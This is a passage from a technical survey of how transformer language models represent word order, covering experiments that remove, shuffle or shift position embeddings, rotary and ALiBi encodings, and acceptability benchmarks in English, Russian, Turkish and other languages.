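Suppose pre-training hides "chased" and "mouse" in "The cat chased the mouse". Both places then hold the same mask token. Without position embeddings, they also have the same input vector, so exchanging them changes nothing. By the proof above, their output vectors must be equal too, so the model makes the same prediction for both places. At best, it can give "chased" and "mouse" a probability of 50% each. With k different hidden words, it can give them an average probability of at most 1/k.

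RoBERTa reads up to 512 tokens at a time in pre-training, and about 60 of them are masks. Without position embeddings, the model cannot connect any of these masks to a particular sentence, let alone a particular place in it.

Position embeddings reduce this problem even in shuffled text. The words of a sentence stay near one another after the shuffle, so a token's position indicates which other tokens come from the same sentence. A sentence of 20 tokens has only two or three masks, which leaves far fewer missing words to choose from. Subwords that stay together are another clue. The model also has position embeddings during fine-tuning, when it first receives sentences in their normal order.

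The control that shuffled words across several sentences removes most of the first advantage. That model scored 12.54 on CoLA, much closer to the score of the model without positions. But it still reached 85.0% on QNLI, compared with 77.59% without positions, and 77.3% on PAWS, compared with 57.22%, so the other advantages must also matter.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found that masked pre-training works much worse without position embeddings. They trained masked models with the architecture of the larger RoBERTa on passages of 128 tokens. Perplexity was 4.06 with learned position embeddings and 147.18 without any. Without positions, a model makes the same prediction at every mask in a passage. Each passage has about 15 masks, so this alone would put perplexity at around 15 if the hidden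 words were all different. The rest of the difference must come from losing other information that word order provides, such as which words are next to each mask.

If identical masks are part of the problem, masking fewer words should reduce it. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) tested this in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, using BERT models trained on an artificial language. A small grammar with fixed probabilities generated the sentences, so the researchers could calculate the true probability of each masked word, both with and without using the order of the remaining words.

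With one hidden word, the probabilities calculated using word order were similar to those calculated without it, and a BERT without position embeddings predicted about as well as one with them. As more words were hidden, the two sets of probabilities diverged. The normal BERT stayed close to those based on order, while the BERT without position embeddings followed those that ignored it. A model without positions thus learned about as much as a bag of words allows, but it did not reconstruct the order.

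The artificial language had a fixed word order, so the result may not hold to the same degree for natural languages. The result also concerns guessing missing words. A single missing word can often be guessed from the others, but an acceptability classifier has to judge sentences with no missing words, where the order may be the only fault.

### Removing positions only for fine-tuning

*A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings* (Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues, 2024) took a normally pre-trained BERT and set its position embeddings to zero for fine-tuning. The table shows averages over three runs. CoLA scores are MCC × 100, QQP and MRPC scores are F1, and the STS-B score is a correlation × 100.

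| Task | With positions | Without positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 59.1 | 23.8 | 35.3 |
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 5.3 |
| MRPC | 89.8 | 84.6 | 5.2 |
| MNLI | 83.6 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| QNLI | 91.0 | 87.2 | 3.8 |
| STS-B | 89.0 | 86.6 | 2.4 |
| RTE | 64.5 | 62.8 | 1.7 |
| QQP | 87.1 | 85.8 | 1.3 |

The CoLA score fell by 60%, and no other task's score fell by more than 6%. When the team also shuffled the words, the results of the models without position embeddings did not noticeably change, as the proof predicts.

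This BERT classifier scored 23.8 on CoLA even though it cannot use the order of its tokens. A model can evidently score in the low twenties from the words alone, so a score in that range is not evidence that it uses word order. The RoBERTa pre-trained on shuffled sentences scored about the same, between 22 and 25, whenever its fine-tuning or test sentences were shuffled.

The classifier may still have received some information about word order through capitalization. The English BERT that Ghosh and colleagues list for their study distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, and a capital often marks the first word of a sentence.

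Hessel and Schofield's BERT scored only 14.3 when they shuffled the sentences in both fine-tuning and testing. It received the same words but also misleading position embeddings, which it had to learn to disregard. Setting the embeddings to zero avoids that problem. The two experiments used different test data and training settings, though, so the nine-point gap may have other causes.

This BERT did much better than the RoBERTa that never had position embeddings, scoring 23.8 against 2.37 on CoLA, 79.7 against 63.35 on MNLI and 87.2 against 77.59 on QNLI. Position embeddings in pre-training therefore seem to help a model learn about words, and much of that benefit remains after they are removed. BERT's markers for the first and second sentence probably also helped on MNLI and QNLI.

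### Adding or replacing embeddings at fine-tuning

Ravishankar and colleagues tested whether adding position embeddings during fine-tuning could repair the RoBERTa pre-trained without them. They gave the model random position embeddings that fine-tuning could adjust, then fine-tuned it on CoLA, MNLI, QNLI, RTE and SST-2. Scores improved only on MNLI. Adding random noise also raised the MNLI score slightly, so they suspect that the new embeddings merely reduced overfitting.

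Adding sinusoidal encodings to the model without positions did not help either. In a separate test, the team replaced the learned position embeddings of the normally trained RoBERTa with sinusoidal ones before fine-tuning, which significantly lowered its scores. They do not report the individual scores for any of these experiments, so the size of the loss on CoLA is unknown.

Sinusoidal encodings can work about as well as learned embeddings when a model uses them from the start of pre-training. Haviv and colleagues' masked model reached a perplexity of 4.07 with sinusoidal encodings and 4.06 with learned embeddings. Problems arise when a model has adapted to one set of position vectors, or to none, and then receives another.

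Random position embeddings must be trained before they reflect which positions are close together, but sinusoidal encodings reflect this from the start. Since the sinusoidal version failed too, the main obstacle is probably the rest of the network. Its query and key matrices were never trained to use position vectors, so the distance between two tokens has no useful effect on their attention scores. Fine-tuning would have to teach all the layers to use positions while also teaching them the task.

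Cirrincione proves that, under certain conditions, the best position table for an order-sensitive task gives every position a different vector. Both the random and the sinusoidal embeddings met that requirement, so distinct vectors are evidently not enough if the network cannot use the differences.

CoLA offers very little data for learning position embeddings. Its training set contains fewer than 100,000 words, and most of its sentences are short, so the embeddings for later positions would get few updates. In pre-training, by comparison, each of the RoBERTa models processed 100,000 batches of about 8,000 text sequences. MNLI has far more labelled examples than CoLA, but a model can do well on it with little use of word order, so its labels provide only a weak training signal for learning positions.

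The models trained on shuffled text were better able to learn from fine-tuning because they already had position embeddings and a network adapted to them. A small labelled dataset may be enough for a network to learn new facts about order, but not to learn how to represent order at all.

This conclusion would be stronger if the team had also tried the repair on PAWS, which has tens of thousands of sentence pairs and depends heavily on word order. It would have been a better test of whether more labelled data can make up for pre-training without positions.

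### How the causal mask reveals position

Without position embeddings, causal language models such as GPT-2 perform much better than models that lack a causal mask, because the mask means that each position can attend to a different number of tokens.

A simple calculation shows how a model could use this. Suppose every text begins with a start marker, and one attention head gives equal weight to all the tokens available to it. Let the marker have the value 1 and every other token the value 0. The marker's own output is 1. For "cats chase mice", the outputs of the three words are then

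1/2, 1/3, 1/4

Each place has a different number, which later operations can convert into a position. In BERT, every token would average over the same four tokens and get 1/4, from which later operations could work out the length of the sentence but not the position of any word.

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove that the first layer of a causal model can recover every token's absolute position. Later layers can then use these positions to calculate distances between tokens. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

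The first layer alone isn't enough for an acceptability judgement. Apart from capitalisation, which could be removed, "The cat chased the mouse." and "Mouse the the chased cat." contain the same tokens, and both end in a full stop. In the first layer, the full stop attends to the vectors of all the earlier tokens, and their order doesn't affect the weighted sum. After this layer, however, the other tokens' vectors depend on what came before them, so from the second layer onwards the full stop can receive information about the order of the whole sentence.

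Experiments from 2022 confirm that models do learn positions in this way. Haviv and colleagues trained causal models with 1.3 billion parameters on a large collection of English text:

| Position information | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 13.10 |
| Learned embeddings | 13.05 |
| Sinusoidal encodings | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 |

ALiBi lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance. The model without position encodings came last in every comparison, but was only 0.05 behind the one with learned embeddings.

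The team then trained probes to predict each token's position from its vector. In the model without position embeddings, the probes did no better than chance at the first layer but could predict position within four layers. By the middle of the network, they did about as well as in the model with learned embeddings. When the team shuffled all the text before a randomly chosen token, the average loss on that token for the model without position embeddings rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model was using the order of the earlier tokens.

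Lasri and colleagues object that comparing causal and masked models in this way is unfair, because a causal model predicts one token at a time while a masked model has to predict many masked tokens at once. This is a good reason not to compare their perplexities directly, but the underlying difference remains, because an encoder without position embeddings produces the same CLS vector for every order of the same words, even when none are masked.

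The mask provides no position information if all the tokens in a text are identical, because every attention head then averages over identical vectors and gives the same result at every position. The calculation above worked only because the start marker had a different value from the words.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the position information to similarities between the vectors of nearby tokens, which can draw on almost the same earlier text.

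### Models with few or no position encodings

Developers are interested in such models mainly because they may handle long texts better. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small causal models on ten artificial tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. In most tasks, training examples had lengths of up to 20 and test examples up to 40. Models without position encodings ranked best overall on the longer examples, ahead of those with rotary or sinusoidal encodings.

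Larger models did not fully reproduce this success. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. It handled longer texts better than a comparable model with rotary encodings, but its perplexity still rose when texts exceeded the training length.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that models without position embeddings also learn more slowly. At the start of training, token vectors are small random numbers and differ little from one another. Attention therefore spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, and averaging similar vectors keeps them similar in later layers. Patterns such as attending to the previous word then take longer to develop. Rotary encodings distinguish positions from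 the first training step.

Their solution was to use rotary encodings for most of pre-training and then remove them. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens, removed the encodings, and trained it on another 2 billion tokens. Its final perplexity matched that of a model that kept its rotary encodings for all 16 billion tokens and was lower than that of a model that never had any.

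The same method worked on existing models. The team removed the encodings from SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, and the model recovered over 95% of its performance on six reasoning benchmarks after less than 5 billion tokens of further training. That was under 1% of its original training, but more than 50,000 times the number of words in CoLA's training set. Even with a causal mask to supply position information, a network needs a lot of text to adjust to losing its encodings. The team also applied the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters, and these did better on long texts than the same models with rescaled rotary encodings.

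Further training of this kind could not restore BERT's sensitivity to word order, because the proof applies to any weights BERT might learn as long as the model has no causal mask or other source of position information.

Other recent designs remove only some of the encodings. RNoPE-SWA and SWAN-GPT, both from 2025, combine layers that use rotary encodings with layers that have none. Kimi K3 has no explicit encoding in any layer.

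None of these studies of causal models measures acceptability. Haviv and colleagues report perplexity, Kazemnejad and colleagues use artificial tasks, and Gelberg and colleagues add reasoning benchmarks and searches for facts in long texts. Cirrincione experiments with BERT on film reviews, where word order matters little, and examines the geometry of position vectors instead of the classifier's performance.

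Low perplexity suggests that a causal model without position encodings has learned a good deal about English word order, but perplexity averages over all kinds of words, so a small loss of accuracy on subject-verb agreement or misplaced particles could go unnoticed. Minimal pairs would test this more directly. Researchers could compare the probabilities of "Mickey looked it up" and "Mickey looked up it" before and after removing a model's rotary encodings, without fine-tuning on CoLA.

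## Shifting positions while keeping the order

Adding the same number to every position in a sentence changes neither its words nor their order, so any change in the model's acceptability judgement is an error.

In their 2022 study of absolute position embeddings, Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of shifting positions while keeping the word order, using two sizes each of RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT. All of them use learned position tables. BART combines an encoder, which reads in both directions, with a decoder that works from left to right.

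### Renumbering a sentence

For a shift of k, the input vector for the token in place i becomes

xᵢ = W[wᵢ] + P[i + k]

When the team shifted every token in this way, all the models did poorly. Leaving the opening special token, such as CLS, in its usual position improved the scores, as did putting an end-of-sentence token before the sentence. Developers usually pack several texts into one input during pre-training and separate them with this token, so it signals that a new text is starting.

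With both adjustments, the position numbers for "The cat chased the mouse" are:

| | CLS | Separator | The | cat | chased | the | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| k = 100 | 1 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 |

The losses the team reports are those that remained after both adjustments.

### Minimal pairs and sentence probability

To test the models before any fine-tuning, Sinha and colleagues used *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark of English minimal pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of grammar. A program generated the sentences from linguists' templates, and crowd workers checked the labels. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) gives the pair "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie" as an example of how the benchmark tests subject-verb agreement.

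The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a lower perplexity. For a causal model and a sentence of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Suppose a model gives the three words of "Angela likes Connie" probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005. Their product is 0.000001, and the perplexity is 100. If the probabilities for "Angela like Connie" are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.004, the perplexity is about 292. The model passes because the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity. For RoBERTa and BART, the team masked each token in turn, as Jentoft and Samuel did with their Norwegian models.

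Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The team shifted both sentences of a pair by the same amount, so a shift that lowers both probabilities equally does not affect accuracy. Accuracy falls only when the model starts to assign the unacceptable sentence a higher probability than the acceptable one.

BLiMP needs no trained classifier, which makes it a more direct test of pre-training than CoLA. However, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that its templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure.

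### Losses before fine-tuning

The team tested shifts in steps of 10. The largest shift was 300 for RoBERTa, which accepts only about 500 tokens, and more than 800 for the other models. Accuracy fell sharply for every model except RoBERTa, and the causal models, GPT-2 and OPT, did worst. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give exact accuracies.

The team also looked for the shift at which each sentence had its lowest perplexity. If the starting position had no effect, these minima would be spread evenly, with about 1% of sentences at each shift. The plots show that more than 70% of sentences had their lowest perplexity at k = 0 for GPT-2 Medium, but fewer than 30% did for the smaller version of GPT-2. RoBERTa and BART had several peaks at other shifts.

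Attention patterns fit these results. The team used 5,000 BLiMP sentences to measure the distance between each token and the tokens that each head attended to. Shifting positions changed these distances drastically in every layer of GPT-2, less in BART and little in RoBERTa.

The causal mask may explain why shifting affects GPT-2 and OPT most. In pre-training, a token numbered 107 always had 106 tokens before it. In the shifted sentence above, "mouse" is numbered 107 but has only six tokens before it. Haviv and colleagues showed that a causal model can infer a token's position from the mask, so shifting gives it two conflicting sources of information about position. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so it doesn't have this conflict.

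The same mismatch raises an objection to the test, since ordinary text never starts at position 103 with nothing before it. Sinha and colleagues left out preceding text because it would also affect the judgement. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* that such shifts can also occur in practice, for example when software for running language models pads the front of a short text to match the length of others in a batch.

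Training on a large corpus does not necessarily prevent the problem, because what a model learns about rows 5 and 6 of its position table does not carry over to rows 105 and 106. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model would need to see all combinations of words in every position, which natural text rarely provides.

The team also gave five OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, written prompts for six other tasks. Accuracy usually fell as the shift grew, often more in the larger models. With five worked examples in the prompt, the losses ranged from 2% to 40%. Some prompts, however, worked best with a nonzero shift. The team left CoLA out of this analysis because OPT did very badly on it even without a shift.

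In the paper's sample code, GPT-2 Medium continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with "the" when the positions are shifted by 10. The shifted version also starts with two special tokens that the original lacks, so either change could have caused the difference.

### The fine-tuning grid

The team then fine-tuned all eight models on CoLA, RTE and MRPC with shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300, and tested each classifier at all four shifts. This gives 16 combinations of training and test shift for each model and task. They chose the training settings separately for each training shift, so a poor result at k = 100 does not come from settings that suited only k = 0. They then repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds.

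The paper shows the results as heat maps without numbers. The ranges below come from the marks on their colour scales, so they are approximate. Each range runs from the worst to the best of the 16 combinations, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | CoLA (MCC) | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, smaller | 46–60 | 70–78 | 80–88 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 35–65 | 68–84 | 80–88 |
| BART, smaller | 42–50 | 62–72 | 74–86 |
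| BART, larger | 46–56 | 70–82 | 82–90 |
| GPT-2 | 10–50 | 50–66 | 55–80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0–50 | 50–70 | 50–85 |
| OPT, 125M | 20–50 | 54–66 | 60–80 |
| OPT, 350M | 35–55 | 66–74 | 74–84 |
| Average of all models | 35–55 | 63–73 | 75–85 |

Scores fell whenever the training and test shifts differed. In the worst case, GPT-2 Medium's judgements on CoLA had almost no relation to the labels. RoBERTa was also less robust on CoLA than on BLiMP, and the larger version's scores had a range of 30 points. Failed fine-tuning runs may explain part of that range, since two scores of 0 among five runs would reduce an average of 65 to 39.

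Shifting positions lowers scores by the most points on CoLA, which Sinha and colleagues describe as the worst affected task. But guessing scores 0 on CoLA and about 50 on RTE, and the average advantage over guessing falls by about 36% on CoLA and 44% on RTE. CoLA stands out much less here than after shuffling, probably because a shift disturbs how the model processes every sentence, whatever the task.

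The paper reports only the MCC for CoLA, so it is unclear whether the classifiers rejected more good sentences or accepted more bad ones.

### Overfitting or a weakness from pre-training

A classifier fine-tuned at k = 0 and tested at k = 100 could fail for two reasons. Fine-tuning may have adapted the network to low position numbers, or pre-training may have left it worse at handling sentences that start later. The cases where the training and test shifts match help to separate these causes. Here is an example with invented scores:

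| Fine-tuned at | Tested at | CoLA (MCC × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | k = 0 | 55 |
| k = 100 | k = 100 | 47 |
| k = 0 | k = 100 | 38 |

The total loss is 17 points. Eight of them remain even when the classifier is fine-tuned at the positions used in the test, so overfitting to other positions cannot explain them. The other nine come from the mismatch between fine-tuning and testing.

In the actual experiment, scores on all three tasks were lower when fine-tuning and evaluation both used a shift of 100, 200 or 300 than when both used zero. Scores also fell when the two shifts differed. The comparison between matching shifts probably understates the weakness from pre-training, because fine-tuning with a shift of 100 can repair some of it. The BLiMP losses also point to a weakness from pre-training, since they appeared without any fine-tuning.

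A bias learned in pre-training explains the matched losses more simply than a bias in the task data. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the task data may be biased towards certain positions, but that seems less likely because CoLA's sentences are separate examples and the experimenter decides where each one starts.

Fine-tuning overfits to positions because CoLA sentences are short. At k = 0, it updates only the first rows of the position table and adapts the rest of the network to them, while the later rows keep their pre-trained values. The team turned off weight decay, which gradually shrinks a model's weights, so that it would not damage these unused rows.

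Training on varied positions is one possible remedy. Sinha and colleagues mention an earlier translation model whose developers shifted its position numbers throughout training, which improved its results on sentence lengths missing from the training data.

### Why distance-based encodings pass

The attention score of two tokens shows why a learned table is vulnerable. Let a and b be their word vectors, in places i and j. Leaving out the learned query and key matrices, the score is

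(a + P[i]) · (b + P[j]) = a·b + a·P[j] + P[i]·b + P[i]·P[j]

A shift replaces P[i] and P[j] with other rows, so only the first term is certain to stay the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total changes for almost all possible weights.

Shaw and colleagues' relative encoding has no such rows. It adds a vector r that depends only on the distance:

a · (b + r[j − i])

Adding 100 to both i and j leaves j − i unchanged. ALiBi's distance penalty is unaffected for the same reason.

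Rotary encoding multiplies the two vectors by rotations R(i) and R(j), whose angles are proportional to the positions. The score is

(R(i)a) · (R(j)b) = a · R(j − i)b

because undoing the first rotation and applying the second leaves only the difference between them. Suppose each position adds 10 degrees. "Cat" and "chased", in places 4 and 5, turn by 40 and 50 degrees. In places 104 and 105 they turn by 1,040 and 1,050 degrees, and the difference is still 10. Since no position vector enters the token vectors themselves, every layer then produces the same output as before.

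Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on 33 public models by adding 256 to every position number, including the first token's. Each model answered 3,000 questions on tasks such as copying words, adding numbers and closing brackets.

| Encoding | Models | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 12 (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT) | −13 to −52 |
| ALiBi | 5 (BLOOM) | 0.03 at most |
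| Rotary | 16 (including Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2) | 0.03 at most |

These results require precise arithmetic. Developers often run models in BFloat16, a faster number format with fewer digits. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that shifting positions in this format slightly changed LLaMA-2-7B's attention, mainly its attention to the first token. The practical effect was small in Zhang and colleagues' tests. All but one of the rotary models stayed within 2.2 points of their unshifted accuracy, while the ALiBi models lost 28 to 36 points at a shift of 1,024.

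### Place in the context in newer models

Rotary models are still sensitive to changes in distance. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the first part of a prompt kept its position numbers and the rest started 64 places later. Accuracy changed under all three encodings, by up to 44 points.

Sinha and colleagues shift the sentence but leave CLS in place, which creates a similar gap and changes the distance between CLS and the other tokens. The gap is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in scores, because scores were worse when CLS moved with the sentence. GPT-2 and OPT also did badly in Zhang and colleagues' test, which had no gap.

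A sentence's actual place in a text can matter too, even when the position encoding depends only on the distance between tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found traces of absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They attribute these traces partly to later tokens dividing their attention among more predecessors. The other source they identify is the first token, which can attend only to itself and serves as a fixed reference point for later tokens. The effect was strongest in the first five positions and small after about 25. Renumbering the positions does not cause it, because every token keeps the same predecessors.

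In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect on memory. They trained Llama-style models with up to 8 billion parameters on text that included repeated passages from books. The models could often continue a passage word for word from its first 50 tokens, but recall fell sharply when the prompt started later in the passage. Starting later also removed the opening text from the prompt, so position may not be the only cause.

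Neither study measured acceptability. Researchers could do so by putting the same neutral text before both sentences of a BLiMP pair and checking whether a rotary model's preference changes. For an isolated sentence, the mathematics implies that a CoLA classifier built on ModernBERT, which has rotary encodings and no causal mask, must produce the same output at k = 0 and k = 100, apart from rounding errors, provided that its classification token moves with the sentence.

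## Languages with freer word order

The Russian sentence "Koshka poymala myshku" means "The cat caught the mouse". The ending -a marks "koshka" as the subject and -u marks "myshku" as the object, so the words can change places without changing who caught whom:

- Koshka poymala myshku. (cat caught mouse)
- Koshka myshku poymala. (cat mouse caught)
- Poymala koshka myshku. (caught cat mouse)
- Poymala myshku koshka. (caught mouse cat)
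- Myshku koshka poymala. (mouse cat caught)
- Myshku poymala koshka. (mouse caught cat)

Taktasheva and colleagues note that Russian allows all six orders of subject, verb and object, while English allows only two. The six differ in emphasis. "Myshku poymala koshka" ("The cat caught the mouse"), for example, suits a listener who has asked what caught the mouse. To say that the mouse caught the cat, a speaker changes the noun endings, giving "Myshka poymala koshku".

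A shuffle test therefore needs new labels in Russian. An English classifier should reject almost every shuffled sentence, but a Russian classifier that rejected the five reordered sentences above would be wrong about all five. Swapping the two nouns also leaves the sentence grammatical, because each noun keeps its ending and the verb still agrees with the subject.

This freedom applies to phrases more than to single words. Adding "v sadu" ("in the garden") gives a five-word sentence with 120 possible orders. The preposition "v" has to come directly before "sadu", which happens in only 24 of them. A Russian speaker might accept most of those 24 in a suitable context, but would reject the other 96. The original labels would therefore be right for some shuffled sentences and wrong for others, so native speakers have to judge the shuffled sentences.

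*Mukayese* (2022) lists all six orders of the Turkish sentence "Ben okula gidiyorum" ("I am going to school") as valid. But *Resources for Turkish Dependency Parsing* (2020) points out that discourse context and the definiteness of nouns limit which orders can be used. An order that is fine in conversation may sound odd in an isolated test sentence.

### Reordered phrases and clauses

Taktasheva and colleagues tested multilingual BERT and the encoder of mBART, a multilingual model that had learned to restore disordered text in pre-training. They used English, Russian and Swedish, and reordered sentences in three ways, with 10,000 pairs of original and altered sentences for each combination:

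- **Within a phrase:** "go to school" becomes "go school to".
- **Between clauses:** "He manages to tell her that she has been resurrected" becomes "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her".
- **Whole sentence:** all the words are in random order.

The syntactic trees built from attention weights survived small changes within a phrase, and also the movement of whole clauses in all three languages. In one Swedish sentence, 86% of the links were correct both before and after a phrase change.

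The team also scored whole sentences by their masked-token probabilities, a method closer to an acceptability judgement, which Jentoft and Samuel used in Norwegian. In all three languages, sentences with a reordered phrase scored highest, and those with moved clauses or fully shuffled words scored significantly lower. The models were sensitive to the larger changes, but their scores did not follow acceptability, because the reordered phrase "go school to" is plainly wrong in English, while the sentence with the moved clause is just about possible. The comparison is also imperfect because the clause test used longer and more complex sentences.

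More attention heads were insensitive to the changes in Russian than in the other two languages, especially when clauses moved. Taktasheva and colleagues suggest that Russian's flexible order and complex syntax make the altered sentences harder to detect. Alternatively, some of those sentences may still have been good Russian. The team used language-specific rules to remove such cases, but their Russian example of a moved clause seems acceptable, if emphatic, once it has a comma. The Swedish version is clearly wrong, because Swedish main clauses need the verb in second place and the moved clause pushes it into third.

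### Guessing a word in a scrambled sentence

*A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) tests whether case endings help a model when word order is disrupted. It evaluates multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, mainly in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian.

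They hid one content word in each sentence, scrambled the sentence and had the model guess the word. A full scramble moved all the words. A partial one moved nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but left function words such as "the" in place. A third version swapped each head word with a word that depends on it, such as "books" with "the" in "the books". The table shows the share of hidden words that the models guessed exactly, from about 300 sentences per language.

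| Model and language | Intact | Full scramble | Partial scramble | Head words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, Chinese | 0.443 | 0.023 | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| mBERT, English | 0.219 | 0.016 | 0.123 | 0.060 |
| mBERT, German | 0.143 | 0.013 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| mBERT, Russian | 0.276 | 0.008 | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| mBERT, Spanish | 0.251 | 0.013 | 0.143 | 0.063 |
| XLM-R, Chinese | 0.325 | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.110 |
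| XLM-R, English | 0.303 | 0.006 | 0.166 | 0.079 |
| XLM-R, German | 0.338 | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.168 |
| XLM-R, Russian | 0.293 | 0.013 | 0.147 | 0.078 |
| XLM-R, Spanish | 0.338 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.100 |

Fully scrambling the word order removed 91 to 98% of the models' accuracy in every language. The models did no better in Russian than in English, despite Russian's case endings. Allowing the models five guesses hardly helped, since the correct Russian word was among the five only about 2% of the time.

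This is strong evidence that the models cannot reconstruct a sentence from endings alone, but weak evidence about the freedom that Russian grammar allows. A full scramble separates prepositions and adjectives from their nouns, so most of the results are bad Russian too. The gap moves with the other words, so the model may have to predict a word in a position where that word doesn't belong. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their scrambles remove both word order and well-formedness, and leave tests using only well-formed reorderings to future work.

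Performance fell less in German than in the other languages when head words were moved. Feldman and colleagues suggest that German's endings and function words reduce the loss. But the procedure also moved fewer words in German (34%) than in English (46%) or Russian (57%), which could explain some of the difference.

The team also replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "analyzed the books" became "analyze the book". This cut mBERT's accuracy in Russian from 0.276 to 0.119 but made almost no difference in Chinese, where words rarely change form. The models therefore seem to make some use of word endings when word order is intact. The evidence is indirect, because the hidden word also changed to its dictionary form and the altered text was no longer natural.

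Turkish could have been the most informative case, but both models scored close to zero even on intact sentences. Turkish builds long words from many parts, and the test required the model to guess every subword correctly. It also excluded words of more than six subwords, which left only 108 comparable sentences for mBERT and 152 for XLM-R. Because scores near zero can barely fall, the results cannot show whether Turkish endings reduce the effect of scrambling on a model.

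### Learning an irregular order

Models might cope better with irregular word order if they were trained on it from the start. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small causal transformers on European Parliament speeches in ten languages. They classed English, French, Portuguese, Swedish and Danish as having fixed word order, and Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish as having free word order.

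They controlled the amount of disorder with a single number, θ. The probability of choosing a new order π is

P(π) = exp(−θ × d(π)) / Z

where d(π) is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a three-word sentence and θ = 1, the original order has a probability of about 0.49, each order one swap away 0.18, each order two swaps away 0.07, and the full reversal 0.02. At θ = 0, all six orders are equally likely. Large negative values favour reversal.

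The team gave all sentences of the same length the same new order, as in the fixed shuffles of the English experiments on "impossible" languages. But they moved whole words rather than subwords, so the pieces of Czech "maluje" ("paints"), "ma" and "luje", stayed together. This matters for comparing languages because shuffling subwords did extra damage, especially in the Baltic, Slavic and Finno-Ugric languages, whose words tend to have more subwords.

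New models were trained on each version of a language and evaluated by surprisal, the average negative log probability of the next token. In all ten languages, surprisal rose as the word order became more irregular, and it was highest around θ = 0. Fully reversing the word order had little effect.

The free-order languages as a group were no more robust than the fixed-order ones. The increase in surprisal at θ = 0 did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.55). With five languages in each group, however, the test could have detected only a large and consistent difference.

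Vocabulary statistics predicted the results better. One of the most useful was coverage, the share of a text made up of its most frequent words. Others included sentence length, word length and the number of different words. Mayer Martins and colleagues fitted a regression to nine languages at a time and predicted the tenth. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in surprisal overall, and an average of 79% at each value of θ. The 79% figure better reflects how well the regression predicts differences between languages, because the 97% also includes the rise in surprisal that all ten share.

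Grammar is still relevant, because languages with many case endings have more distinct word forms, so a few frequent words cover less of the text. The coverage curves separated the free-order languages from the fixed-order ones. Vocabulary may therefore measure some of the same differences more finely, and ten languages are too few to identify a cause.

A scrambled language also differs from one with free word order. A Czech speaker chooses among several orders to suit the context, whereas the experiment imposed one arbitrary order on all sentences of the same length. The experiment shows how hard irregular orders are to learn, but does not test whether a model accepts the alternative orders that Czech allows.

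### Acceptability corpora outside English

Corpora modelled on CoLA test acceptability directly, usually with examples from experts instead of the automatic swaps and deletions in ScaLA. *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025) describes the largest such corpus for French. It includes 25,153 sentences from the Quebec government's online language guide, which marks correct examples in green and incorrect ones in red, and another 2,675 from the Académie française.

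CoLA leaves out sentences that break only a rule taught in school, but QFrCoLA includes many of them. For example, it labels "rencontrer les besoins", a literal translation of the English "meet the needs", as unacceptable, although many French speakers in Quebec might find it natural.

The Russian corpus, *RuCoLA*, has 9,837 sentences from linguistics publications and school examination material, and 3,608 from translation and paraphrasing programs. Crowd workers judged the machine-generated sentences, whose faults include repetition, nonsense and grammatical errors.

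Altinok (2025), in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, built a Turkish corpus called TrCoLA from textbook sentences. A language model wrote three faulty versions of each of 3,630 original sentences, and human reviewers kept 6,686 of the 10,890 versions. Elsewhere the paper contradicts this account, stating that linguists wrote all of TrCoLA without a language model. At least three of four annotators had to agree on each label, which helps to exclude sentences that were meant to be faulty but are still good Turkish. This is a particular risk in a language with so many possible word orders.

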